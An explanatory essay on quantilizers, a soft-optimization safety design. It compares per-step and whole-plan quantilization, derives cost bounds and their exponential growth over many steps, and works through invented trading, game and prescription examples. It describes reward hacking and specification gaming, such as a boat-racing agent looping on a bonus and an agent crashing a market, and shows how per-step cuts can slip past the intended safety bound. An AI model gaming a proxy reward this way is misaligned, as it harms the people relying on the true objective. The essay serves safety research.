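# Quantilizing each step or the whole plan: cost bounds and dynamic consistency

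## What a quantilizer is and what it guarantees

A quantilizer is a decision-making agent designed to limit how hard it pursues its objective. An ordinary optimizer scores the available options and takes the best one. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of options, such as the actions a competent person might take in the same situation. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of them and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, set out the design in a 2016 workshop paper called "Quantilizers". *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes it as more a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build today.

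Quantilizers are a kind of soft optimizer, an agent that deliberately limits how hard it optimizes. They interest theorists because they come with a guarantee about harm the score doesn't measure: on average, a quantilizer causes at most 1/q times as much of it as the trusted source would. This guarantee covers a single choice. When an agent makes many choices, as most do, a designer can quantilize each action separately or the whole plan at once, and the two procedures lead to different behaviour and different guarantees.

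### A score that fails at the extremes

Designers can seldom specify everything they want from a machine, so they give it a proxy utility U, which is an imperfect score. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a program that learned to score more points in a boat-racing game by circling endlessly through one bonus than by finishing the race. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives an example with higher stakes, in which an agent tasked with making money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

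In both cases the score is a fair guide to ordinary options but a bad guide to extreme ones. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The harm depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. According to results collected in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), keeping an ever smaller top fraction by proxy score continues to help if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, further selection becomes useless and then harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by the point past which more selection lowers the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising. According to a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026),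 a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective, but an agent with suitably limited capabilities can still use the same proxy to improve on the status quo.

Taylor's proposal leaves the score as it is and brings in another piece of knowledge, namely which options are ordinary.

### The definition, with ten options

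The base distribution p gives the probability p(a) that the trusted source picks option a. A q-quantilizer ranks the options from highest to lowest expected U and takes the top portion with total base probability q. It then samples from that portion in proportion to p. An option wholly inside the portion gets probability p(a)/q, and an option below it gets zero.

Suppose a human broker would choose each of ten trades equally often, and q = 0.2. Trade J, the most profitable, also disturbs the market. The proxy does not register this, and in the same units as U the damage comes to 5. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

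| Trade | Proxy utility U | Base probability p | Probability under the 0.2-quantilizer | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| I | 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| H | 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The broker scores 5.5 on average with an expected hidden cost of 0.5, for a true value of 5. A maximizer always takes J, which scores 10 with a hidden cost of 5, so its true value is also 5. The quantilizer scores 9.5 on average with an expected hidden cost of 2.5, for a true value of 7.

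With q = 1 a quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer over the options with nonzero base probability. Sometimes the cut falls inside an option, as with q = 0.25, where trades J and I would get probability 0.4 each and H the remaining 0.2. When options at the cut have equal scores, Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the leftover probability among them in proportion to p. Neither choice affects the results below.

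### The cost bound

Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. By construction it obeys a ceiling:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every option a.

Now take any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all options:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost and the right side is 1/q times that of the base distribution, which completes the proof. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of the distribution it samples from, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions incur it. In the table, the bound holds with equality (2.5 is five times 0.5) because the quantilizer favours the only costly trade. If the damage had come from trade C instead, the quantilizer would have caused none.

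The guarantee does not depend on the number of options. If the ten trades were replaced with a thousand equally likely ones, and the best had a hidden cost of 500, the broker's expected cost would still be 0.5 and the 0.2-quantilizer's would still be 2.5, but the maximizer's would rise to 500.

The ceiling is also necessary for the cost bound. If a rule chose some option more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, a cost on that option alone would break the bound. So a rule satisfies the bound for every non-negative cost exactly when it respects the ceiling on every option.

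### Why no other rule scores higher under the same bound

Taylor's other main result is that the quantilizer gets the most proxy utility the ceiling permits. The reason is easy to see: the ceiling limits how much probability each option can hold, and the best anyone can do is to fill the options from the top. A short calculation makes this exact. Let P be any rival rule that respects the ceiling, let m be the score at which the quantilizer's cut falls, and consider the sum

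Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) · (U(a) − m).

For options that score above m, the quantilizer's probability is at the ceiling, so neither factor is negative. For options that score below m, the quantilizer assigns zero probability, so neither factor is positive. The product is at least zero in both cases, and it is zero for options that score exactly m, so the sum is at least zero. Since Q and P each add up to one, the terms with m cancel, and the expected U under Q is therefore at least the expected U under P.

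An agent that takes trade J half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine has the same worst-case cost multiplier as the 0.2-quantilizer, five, but it averages 7.5 where the quantilizer averages 9.5. A more practical alternative is best-of-N sampling, which draws N options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as a widely used way of steering language models. The ceiling also applies to best-of-N, with q = 1/N, because the system can only end up with option a if it draws a at least once in N tries, and the chance of that is at most N·p(a). The expected cost of best-of-five is therefore at most five times that of the base distribution, and on the ten trades it averages about 8.8. The paper finds that best-of-N remains open to reward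 hacking, which is compatible with the ceiling because the ceiling limits expected damage but does not eliminate it.

The optimality result applies to a designer who knows nothing about the hidden cost beyond its average under p. A designer who knew that trade J was the dangerous one would exclude it and do better than any quantilizer.

Such a designer still has to choose q. If the hidden cost averages at most k under the base distribution, the expected true value of a quantilizer's choice is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. Carey restates and proves this form of Taylor's guarantee. For the ten trades with k = 0.5, this floor is 5 at q = 1, rises to about 7.3 at q = 0.3, and falls back to 5 at q = 0.1. With k = 2, the floor is highest under much milder optimization, at q = 0.6.

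The argument also explains why a quantilizer has to randomize. An agent that picks option a with certainty makes it 1/p(a) times as likely as it is under the base distribution, where p(a) is its base probability. With ten equally likely trades, that is a factor of ten. With a continuous range of options, such as steering angles, any single option has base probability zero and the factor is infinite. Carey points out that the same problem affects rules that look moderate, such as picking the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human demonstrations. Such a rule still picks a single action, and that action may carry all of the hidden cost.

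### Measuring the distance from the base distribution

An option's density ratio is the probability that the agent picks it divided by its probability under the base distribution. For the quantilizer in the table, the ratio is 5 for trades I and J and 0 for the rest. Two common measures summarize all the density ratios in one number. Max-divergence, written D∞, is the logarithm of the largest ratio. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of the ratios' logarithms, weighted by how often the agent picks each option. Both are Rényi divergences, a family that *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) covers in full.

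Max-divergence, D∞, is the divergence that controls hidden costs. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (Kurri, Kosut and Sankar, 2022) includes a formula in which D∞ is the logarithm of the largest possible ratio between a non-negative function's expected value under one distribution and its expected value under the other. The paper is not about costs, but if the function is a hidden cost, this largest ratio is the worst-case cost multiplier.

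KL divergence can be small while that multiplier is very large. Suppose the broker would make a ruinous trade once in a million decisions, and an agent makes it once in a hundred but otherwise behaves just like the broker. The density ratio of the ruinous trade is 10,000, so the agent may cause 10,000 times the broker's expected hidden cost. Its KL divergence, in natural logarithms, is only about 0.08, because KL divergence averages the log of the ratio over the agent's decisions, and only one in a hundred of those is the ruinous trade. The 0.2-quantilizer has a larger KL divergence, about 1.61, but a cost multiplier of only 5.

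For a quantilizer, KL divergence and max-divergence both equal log(1/q) if there are no ties and the cut falls between options. Every option it might choose then has a density ratio of exactly 1/q, so the average of the logarithms equals the largest. If the cut splits an option, KL divergence is slightly lower than max-divergence. With q = 0.25 and the ten trades, KL divergence is 1.25 and max-divergence is 1.39.

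### The guarantee is relative to the base distribution

The guarantees so far are all relative to p, so they are weak if p's own expected cost is high. If 1% of the broker's trades were frauds that scored above all honest trades, a 0.01-quantilizer would commit fraud every time and still satisfy its bound.

A good base distribution protects against strategies that no one thought to forbid. One objection to agents that look only for a good-enough option is that they could get one very effectively by building a powerful maximizer and handing it the job. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. If a person would delegate this way once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand.

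The proof also requires that costs are never negative, but ordinary human actions can do good that the proxy misses. Suppose trades I and J each do hidden damage of 6.5 and the other eight each bring a hidden gain of 1. The broker's hidden effects still average a loss of 0.5. The quantilizer does the damage but gets none of the gains, so its true value is 3, below the broker's 5. Carey extends Taylor's bound to hidden gains with a known ceiling, and this example exactly reaches the extended bound. Carey also proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, every strategy other than pure imitation can do arbitrarily badly.

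In practice, p would probably come from a model trained to predict people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why staying close to such a model may be less useful than it seems. In unfamiliar situations, a predictor that accounts for its uncertainty gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and an optimizing agent can amplify that probability. Their theorems cover agents held close to the model by KL divergence, but quantilizers can amplify it too, because density ratios multiply. If the model makes an action r times as likely as the person does, a quantilizer built on the model can make it up to r/q times as likely, and if the person's probability is zero, there is no bound. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though they note that the version with formal guarantees is intractable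 and must be approximated before it can be tested.

### What counts as an option

These proofs hold whatever the options are. An option might be a single trade, a policy (a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation that may arise), or a trajectory (a complete sequence of situations and actions). When Carey applies the theory to video games, the options are whole policies and the scores are totals over a complete episode of play. A designer could instead treat each button press as an option and quantilize again at every frame, although MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In either case, the theorem's 1/q bound applies only to the cost of a single option, as the designer has defined it. The one-shot theory does not settle whether an agent that acts a thousand times has made one choice or a thousand.

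## Quantilizing each action compared with quantilizing the whole plan

Quantilizing each action differs from quantilizing the whole plan even when the quantilizer acts only twice. Taylor showed this in 2015 with an example that represents every probability as an area. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps, and the gap between the two designs grows very quickly with the number of steps.

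### The two agents

Suppose an agent acts n times. Before each action it is in some situation h, which includes everything that has happened so far. The base distribution gives probability p(a|h) to each available action a. If the trusted source is a human broker, p(a|h) is the probability that the broker would make trade a after the events in h.

A per-step quantilizer chooses each action separately. In situation h, it quantilizes over the available actions with p(a|h) as the base distribution, observes the result, and repeats the procedure with the same q.

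To rank the actions, the agent needs a forecast of how the run will continue, because an action's value can depend on the actions that follow. A designer could score each action as if the base distribution would choose all later actions, or as if the agent would keep quantilizing, and the two forecasts can produce different rankings. In the examples below, the payoffs add up and no action affects the later options, so the forecast does not affect the ranking.

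A whole-plan quantilizer scores each complete sequence of actions by its expected total proxy utility, quantilizes once over these sequences and carries out the one it draws. The base probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, p(a₁|h₁) · p(a₂|h₂) · … · p(aₙ|hₙ). If chance events can occur between actions, the plans should be policies, because a fixed list of actions can't adapt to those events. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) defines a quantilizer as an algorithm that samples from the top fraction q of policies.

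A whole-plan quantilizer treats the plan as a single option, so the 1/q cost bound covers its complete run, even if the cost depends on a complicated combination of actions. A per-step quantilizer applies the 1/q bound only to each action, which restricts the run as a whole much less.

### Two games

In Taylor's example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount, then does the same in a second, independent game. The base distribution is uniform over pairs of numbers, and q = 0.125. Each pair is a point in a square with sides of length 1, so the base probability of any set of pairs is its area.

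The per-step quantilizer picks each number from the top eighth of the range, between 0.875 and 1. Its pairs are spread evenly over a square with sides of 0.125 and an area of 1/64, so each pair in the square is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution.

The whole-plan quantilizer ranks pairs by their sum. The pairs that sum to at least 1.5 form a triangle in the same corner, with two sides of length 0.5 and an area of ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. These pairs are the top eighth, so the quantilizer makes each one 8 times as likely as before. They include lopsided pairs that the per-step agent would never choose, such as those with a first number of 0.6 and a second of at least 0.9.

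Taylor then supposes that only pairs in the small square have a hidden cost. Let that cost be 64. The base distribution lands in the square with probability 1/64, so its expected cost is 1. The per-step quantilizer always lands there, so its expected cost is 64. The whole-plan quantilizer lands there with probability 1/8, because the square takes up that fraction of the triangle, so its expected cost is 8.

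These are worst cases, and a different hidden cost could reverse the order. If only lopsided pairs did harm, the per-step quantilizer would do none, while the whole-plan quantilizer could do up to eight times as much as the base distribution. But a designer who does not know which plans are harmful has to allow for the harm being exactly where the agent concentrates its choices, and the per-step quantilizer concentrates them eight times as tightly as the whole-plan quantilizer.

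### The same risk for both agents

Taylor's example concerns costs, but the average payoffs are also easy to calculate. The per-step quantilizer averages 0.9375 in each game, for a total of 1.875. The whole-plan quantilizer's average pair is the triangle's centre of gravity, which is the average of its corners (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). This is 5/6 in each game, for a total of 5/3, or about 1.667. The base distribution's average total is 1.

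The per-step quantilizer accepts more risk than the whole-plan quantilizer and scores higher, but it loses this advantage when both have the same worst-case multiplier of 64. Setting the whole-plan quantilizer's cut to q = 1/64 gives it that multiplier, and it then samples from a smaller triangle. If the two equal sides have length t, then t²/2 = 1/64, so t is about 0.177 and the pairs sum to at least 1.823. The average total is 2 − 2t/3, or about 1.882, which is slightly more than the per-step quantilizer's 1.875.

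If a per-step quantilizer's cut is the square root of 0.125, about 0.354, its multiplier over both steps is 8, the same as the whole-plan quantilizer's. It picks each number from between 0.646 and 1, so the sum averages 1.646, which is less than the whole-plan quantilizer's 1.667.

| Agent | Cut q | Pairs it can pick | Worst-case cost multiplier | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | all | 1 | 1 |
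| Per-step | 0.354 | both numbers at least 0.646 | 8 | 1.646 |
| Whole-plan | 0.125 | sum at least 1.5 | 8 | 1.667 |
| Per-step | 0.125 | both numbers at least 0.875 | 64 | 1.875 |
| Whole-plan | 1/64 | sum at least 1.823 | 64 | 1.882 |

The per-step rule loses a little because it checks each number separately. With q = 0.125 it accepts 0.88 and 0.88, which total 1.76, but rejects 0.87 and 1, which total 1.87. It can never do better than a whole-plan quantilizer with the same multiplier, because Taylor's optimality theorem applies to every rule that keeps within the same ceiling on complete plans, including per-step rules. With two games the loss is about 1% or less, and a designer might well ignore it.

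### From two steps to n

To find the multiplier for a longer run, compare how likely the agent and the base distribution are to produce the same sequence. Let Q be the per-step quantilizer's probability. The density ratio of the whole sequence is the product of the ratios of its steps:

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) / p(a₁, …, aₙ) = [Q(a₁|h₁)/p(a₁|h₁)] · … · [Q(aₙ|hₙ)/p(aₙ|hₙ)] ≤ (1/q)ⁿ.

Chance events in the environment cancel out of this ratio because they have the same probabilities whichever agent is acting. Each factor is at most 1/q, and it equals 1/q whenever the action lies wholly inside the top portion. A hidden cost that falls only on sequences of such actions therefore reaches the full multiplier of (1/q)ⁿ. This applies to costs that can depend on the whole sequence, but in independent games with additive costs, the multiplier stays at 1/q.

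Gillen's essay offers another way to see the result. It extends the cost bound to any agent whose distribution over policies is a reweighted version of the base distribution, replacing q with the average weight under the base distribution divided by the largest weight. In a series of n independent games, a per-step quantilizer in effect gives weight 1 to every plan whose actions all fall in the top q fraction for their step, and 0 to every other plan. The average weight is then the probability that n actions drawn from the base distribution all fall in the top q fraction, which is qⁿ. In the worst case, quantilizing each step at q is therefore as severe as quantilizing the whole plan at qⁿ.

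With q = 0.1, the multiplier is 100 after two steps, a million after six and 10¹⁰⁰ after a hundred. With q = 0.5, which discards only the worse half of the actions at each step, the multiplier still passes a million after 20 steps.

Statisticians meet the same growth when they use records of one policy's behaviour to estimate how well another would do. One method reweights each recorded run by its density ratio, and the growth of these weights with the length of the run is called the *curse of horizon*. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) illustrates it with an agent that steps left or right around a circle. Suppose one policy goes right 40% of the time and another 60%. A run of 100 steps to the right is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as likely under the second policy, since each step contributes a factor of 1.5. Yet in the long run each policy spends equal time at every point on the circle. A mild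 preference that persists for long enough will therefore produce this growth, even without a sharp cut like a quantilizer's.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) measures the effect by the average squared density ratio under the policy that produced the records. Each step multiplies this average by one plus a measure of how far the two policies differ. For a per-step quantilizer whose cuts fall between actions, this factor is exactly 1/q, so the average squared ratio after n steps equals the worst-case multiplier. The survey also reports estimates of such an average from 100,000 simulated runs. The estimate for 64 steps was lower than the estimate for 32, although the true average cannot fall as steps are added. This happened because the runs that contribute most to the average are so rare that the simulation did not draw them.

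It would also be difficult to check a per-step quantilizer's safety by studying the trusted source. With q = 0.1, the agent always chooses from the top 10% of actions, but the source does so a hundred times in a row with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Records of the source's behaviour will almost certainly not include such a run.

### A hundred steps

In an example that is not from the literature, an agent takes 100 independent steps. Under the base distribution, the payoff of each step is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the total payoff has mean 0 and standard deviation √100 = 10.

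If payoffs follow a standard normal distribution, the top fraction q has an average payoff of φ(z)/q, where z is the lowest payoff in that fraction and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For q = 0.1, z is 1.282 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the top tenth averages 1.755.

The per-step quantilizer earns that average at every step, so its expected total is 100 × 1.755 = 175.5. This is 17.5 standard deviations above the base distribution's mean, and a run sampled from the base distribution would reach it with probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹. Even if every payoff fell exactly at the cut, the lowest possible value, the quantilizer would total 128.

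The whole-plan quantilizer ranks plans by their totals and selects from the top tenth. The totals are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10, so the top tenth averages 10 × 1.755, or about 17.5. The trusted source does at least that well in about one run out of 25.

A designer could also keep the per-step method and weaken the cut until the multiplier for the whole run is back to 10. The cut has to be 0.1^(1/100), or about 0.977, so the agent rejects only the worst 2.3% of actions at each step. With z about −2.00 and φ(z) about 0.0540, each step averages 0.0540/0.977 = 0.0553, and the expected total over 100 steps is only about 5.5.

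If a whole-plan quantilizer has the same multiplier as the per-step quantilizer, 10¹⁰⁰, its cut falls at 21.27 standard deviations, and the plans above the cut average about 213.

| Agent | Cut q | Worst-case cost multiplier | Expected total | Standard deviations above the base mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 0.977 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Whole-plan | 0.1 | 10 | 17.5 | 1.75 |
| Per-step | 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 175.5 | 17.5 |
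| Whole-plan | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 213 | 21.3 |

At a multiplier of 10, the per-step method now earns less than a third as much as the whole-plan method, whereas in the two games the loss was barely noticeable. The weakened per-step quantilizer can only remove rare bad actions. The actions above its cut keep the same relative probabilities, so an excellent action gains no advantage over a mediocre one. The whole-plan quantilizer allows an occasional bad step and favours plans with slightly higher payoffs, by about 0.175 per step on average. The difference is larger over 10,000 steps with the same multiplier, where the expected payoff is 175.5 for the whole-plan quantilizer and about 8.6 for the per-step quantilizer.

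Suppose a broker places an unusually aggressive order one time in ten, independently of earlier orders. A single such order does no damage, but a hundred in a row would crash the market. The broker would cause a crash with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause one with probability at most 10⁻⁹⁹. If the proxy utility favours aggressive orders, a per-step quantilizer with the same q is certain to cause a crash, although none of its orders would look strange coming from the broker. The per-step cost bound still holds, but it offers no protection because it permits an expected cost 10¹⁰⁰ times the broker's. The broker's expected cost is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ times the cost of a crash, so the bound permits the full cost of a crash.

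### A chain of 99th-percentile actions

The same problem comes up in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution*, a discussion that Alex Altair started on LessWrong in 2023. Altair asked why a quantilizer should risk sampling the most extreme actions when it could sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th.

One respondent accepts this for a single decision if most of the disastrous options lie above the 99th percentile and a 99th-percentile action is good enough for the task. But they warn that a chain of 100 actions at the 99th percentile is not a 99th-percentile policy. Such a chain soon leaves the range of human behaviour, and the usual guarantee for quantilizers no longer applies. A commenter on Gillen's essay says the classic problem with quantilizers is that a policy can be unlikely as a whole even if each of its actions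 is likely.

In the 100-step example, a 99th-percentile action scores 2.33, so a hundred of them total about 233, while a 99th-percentile plan totals about 23. The trusted source would reach 233 less than once in 10¹¹⁹ runs.

Altair's other suggestion, sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, does not help much if the agent applies it at every step. The average payoff per step falls from 1.755 to 1.654 and the expected total from 175.5 to about 165, which is still 16.5 standard deviations above the mean. The worst-case multiplier rises because the agent now samples from 9% of the actions instead of 10%. Excluding the top 1% of actions protects against a disaster that a single extreme action would cause, but not against one that takes a hundred moderately unusual actions.

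The reply does not conclude that designers should always avoid such chains. Ordinary behaviour is enough for an AI that stacks blocks, but not for one that has to cure cancer or supervise the training of a superhuman AI. If a task requires something people are very unlikely to do, a designer can't also restrict the AI to likely behaviour. It may therefore not be all bad that chained actions lead somewhere new, and moderating each action may have benefits, though the reply acknowledges that nobody quite understands them yet.

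The point about difficult tasks is correct, and it applies to more than quantilizers. Suppose the trusted source would produce a successful plan once in a million attempts. A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.01 then succeeds at most once in 10,000 attempts. Any agent that succeeds half the time makes the successful plans, as a group, 500,000 times as likely as they were under the source. If those plans share a hidden cost, the expected cost from them rises by the same factor. A designer who wants reliable success at such a task has to accept a large worst-case multiplier.

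However, this is not a reason to prefer per-step cuts. A designer who accepts a multiplier of 500,000 can set a whole-plan cut of 1/500,000, and no per-step quantilizer with the same multiplier will have a higher expected proxy utility. A whole-plan cut also lets the designer choose the multiplier to suit the task, whereas with a fixed per-step cut the multiplier grows with every additional action, whether or not the task requires anything unusual. Moderate actions may bring some further benefit, but showing this would require knowledge about where the hidden costs lie, and the reply includes none.

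Per-step selection has a clear computational advantage. The simplest way to approximate a whole-plan quantilizer is best-of-N sampling over complete plans, with N about 1/q, which is easy for q = 0.1 but impossible for q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An agent that draws ten candidate actions at each of 100 steps and takes the best each time needs only a thousand draws, yet it can make some plans nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. A designer who intended only mild optimization could build such an agent.

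## How splitting a decision or repeating the cut adds selection pressure

How hard a per-step quantilizer selects depends partly on how many steps the designer divides the task into. For example, choosing a trade can be one step, or two if the agent chooses a market and then a trade within it. Selection also increases if the designer uses a quantilizer's output as a new base distribution and quantilizes again. In both cases, the agent moves further from the trusted source even though q stays the same.

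### One choice in two stages

In an invented example, four options have proxy utilities of 0, 8, 5 and 6, the base distribution gives each a probability of 1/4, and q = 1/2. An agent that chooses among all four at once keeps the top half, 8 and 6, and picks between them with equal probability, for an average proxy utility of 7.

Now suppose the agent first chooses between two branches, {0, 8} and {5, 6}, and then chooses an option within the branch. The base distribution gives each branch probability 1/2, so each option still has probability 1/4. But the quantilizer always chooses the branch it values more and then the better option there.

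The quantilizer's first choice depends on how it models the second. If it models the second choice as a draw from the base distribution, {0, 8} is worth 4 and {5, 6} is worth 5.5, so it enters {5, 6} and ends with 6 for certain. If it accounts for its own second cut, {0, 8} is worth 8 and {5, 6} is worth 6, so it enters {0, 8} and ends with 8 for certain.

| Procedure | Possible results | Average utility | Worst-case cost multiplier |
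|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0, 5, 6, 8 | 4.75 | 1 |
| One cut, q = 0.5 | 6, 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Two cuts, q = 0.5, expecting the base distribution next | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Two cuts, q = 0.5, expecting its own cut next | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Two cuts, q = 0.707 | 0, 5, 6, 8 | 5.69 | 2 |

The agent that ends with 6 scores less than the single cut and has twice the multiplier. Weakening each cut to 0.707, the square root of one half, brings the multiplier back to 2, but the average score falls to 5.69. At that cut {5, 6} ranks higher under both forecasts, because an agent in {0, 8} would now end with 0 about 29% of the time.

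The grouping matters too. With the branches {0, 5} and {6, 8}, both forecasts lead to 8.

### What the agent assumes about later steps

The instruction "quantilize each action" therefore doesn't specify how the agent should forecast its later steps. Forecasting with the base distribution is easier, because a designer can estimate the forecast from records of the trusted source. It is also accurate if a person will make the later choices, as when an agent picks a shortlist and a human picks from it. If the agent makes those choices itself, the forecast of its behaviour is wrong.

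An agent that foresees its own cuts avoids this mistake, but its selection can become extreme. With q = 1/2 and 1,024 equally likely options that have different scores, a single cut leaves the best 512. If the designer arranges the same options as ten successive two-way choices, the agent ends with the best of all 1,024, as a maximizer would. At the last choice it takes the better of two options, so at the choice before that it values each pair by its better member and picks the pair that contains the best of the four. The same reasoning applies to every earlier choice.

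An agent that forecasts with the base distribution also ends up with one option, which is 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution. That option may not have the highest score, because the agent values each branch by its average. One option with a badly inflated score therefore influences the early choices less than it would if the agent foresaw its own cuts. This may help when the proxy errs mostly on isolated extremes, but it does not improve the worst-case bound.

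### Is there a natural unit of decision?

What counts as one action can be arbitrary for a language model. The model writes a reply one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so each token can be treated as an action. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) follows a common convention and treats the complete reply as a single action. Both descriptions are correct. Even if each token is treated as an action, dividing the same text into shorter tokens would make a per-token quantilizer apply more selection pressure.

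One possible natural unit is everything the agent does between two pieces of new information. This would merge the two stages of the four-option example, because the agent learns nothing between them. But if the agent glanced at a clock between the stages, they would be separate again, so the rule needs a standard for which information counts.

Complete policies are a better candidate for the unit of choice. A whole-plan quantilizer gives the same result however the designer groups the four options, because each complete path keeps its base probability of 1/4. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* also uses the policy as the unit of choice. It adapts quantilizers to Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting in a changing environment, and represents the unknown cost as an unknown penalty in the reward.

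Even with a whole-plan quantilizer, someone has to decide where a plan ends. If it starts a new plan every morning, it is a per-step quantilizer whose steps are days. No unit of planning suits every task, and the sensible choice depends on how long a span of behaviour the 1/q bound has to cover. This dependence on grouping is specific to cuts, since splitting a decision doesn't affect KL-penalised choice. It gives anyone who controls how options are presented to the agent some influence over what it chooses.

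### Cutting the agent's own output

Repeating the cut increases the pressure even when there is only one choice to make. After one cut, each option wholly inside the top fraction q has probability p(a)/q. If the designer quantilizes this new distribution with the same scores, the second cut keeps options whose new probabilities add up to q, so their original probabilities add up to q². Each of them now has probability p(a)/q². After k rounds, the agent is exactly a q^k-quantilizer of the original distribution.

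Ten rounds at q = 0.5 are thus equivalent to one cut at 1/1,024. Each round looks mild on its own because no option becomes more than twice as likely as in the round before. Unlike repeated cuts on separate actions, repeated cuts on the same choice still produce a quantilizer, so the result has the highest expected proxy utility for its multiplier.

*BOND* (2024) uses the corresponding fact for best-of-N sampling. Applying best-of-N to a best-of-N distribution gives best-of-N², and M rounds give best-of-N^M. The method trains a language model to imitate its own best-of-N output, then repeats the process from the trained model. In experiments with N fixed at 2 or 4, the reward kept rising from round to round, whereas it levelled off in runs trained towards a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target. At a given divergence from the original model, the repeated runs earned about as much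 reward as the single-target runs, as expected from the algebra. Google used a version with N = 2 to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

The same growth can happen without anyone intending to optimize. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a cycle in which an image generator offers K pictures, users keep one, and the next generator learns from the pictures they kept. A picture's probability grows by less than a factor of K in each round. But over many rounds the generator converges on the highest-scoring pictures the first generator could produce, and the variation in their scores disappears.

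Fresh data from the trusted source can stop this growth. Suppose a share m of each round's distribution comes from the original base distribution and the rest from the latest cut. If the best option is rare and now has density ratio r, its next ratio is m + (1 − m)r/q. With q = 0.5 and three quarters fresh data, the ratio never exceeds 1.5. With one quarter fresh data, it grows by at least half in every round until the option is no longer rare. Fresh data therefore limits the growth only if m exceeds 1 − q.

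### The cross-entropy method

Engineers have long used repeated cuts as a search technique. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidates from a distribution, scores them, keeps the top fraction, refits the distribution to those candidates and repeats. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) gives keeping the best 10 of 100 as a typical setting. *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents by repeatedly drawing a small batch from a store of past runs and training on the best ones. This matched two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, on a box-pushing puzzle and matched published baselines on a search task.

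If the refitted distribution reproduced the surviving candidates exactly, k rounds would be equivalent to a q^k-quantilizer. In practice, the method refits a simple family of distributions, which can produce options that the original source never did.

Suppose a doctor prescribes drug A to a quarter of patients, drug B to a quarter and neither to the rest. The doctor never prescribes both, because together they are poisonous. The proxy utility counts the drugs prescribed, and q = 0.5. The first cut keeps the prescriptions for A alone and for B alone. *Sparse and silent coding in neural circuits* (2010) describes a common refit for yes-or-no components, which records only how often each component occurs among the survivors. Each drug occurs in half of the surviving prescriptions, so the refitted distribution prescribes both to a quarter of patients. The second cut keeps all the double prescriptions,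 and the refit raises the frequency of each drug to three quarters. Double prescriptions now make up 9/16 of the total, so the third cut keeps only double prescriptions.

After three rounds, every patient gets both drugs. An exact 1/8-quantilizer of the doctor's prescriptions would still give each patient only one. The doctor never prescribes both, so the density ratio of the double prescription is infinite, and no multiple of the doctor's expected cost bounds the harm.

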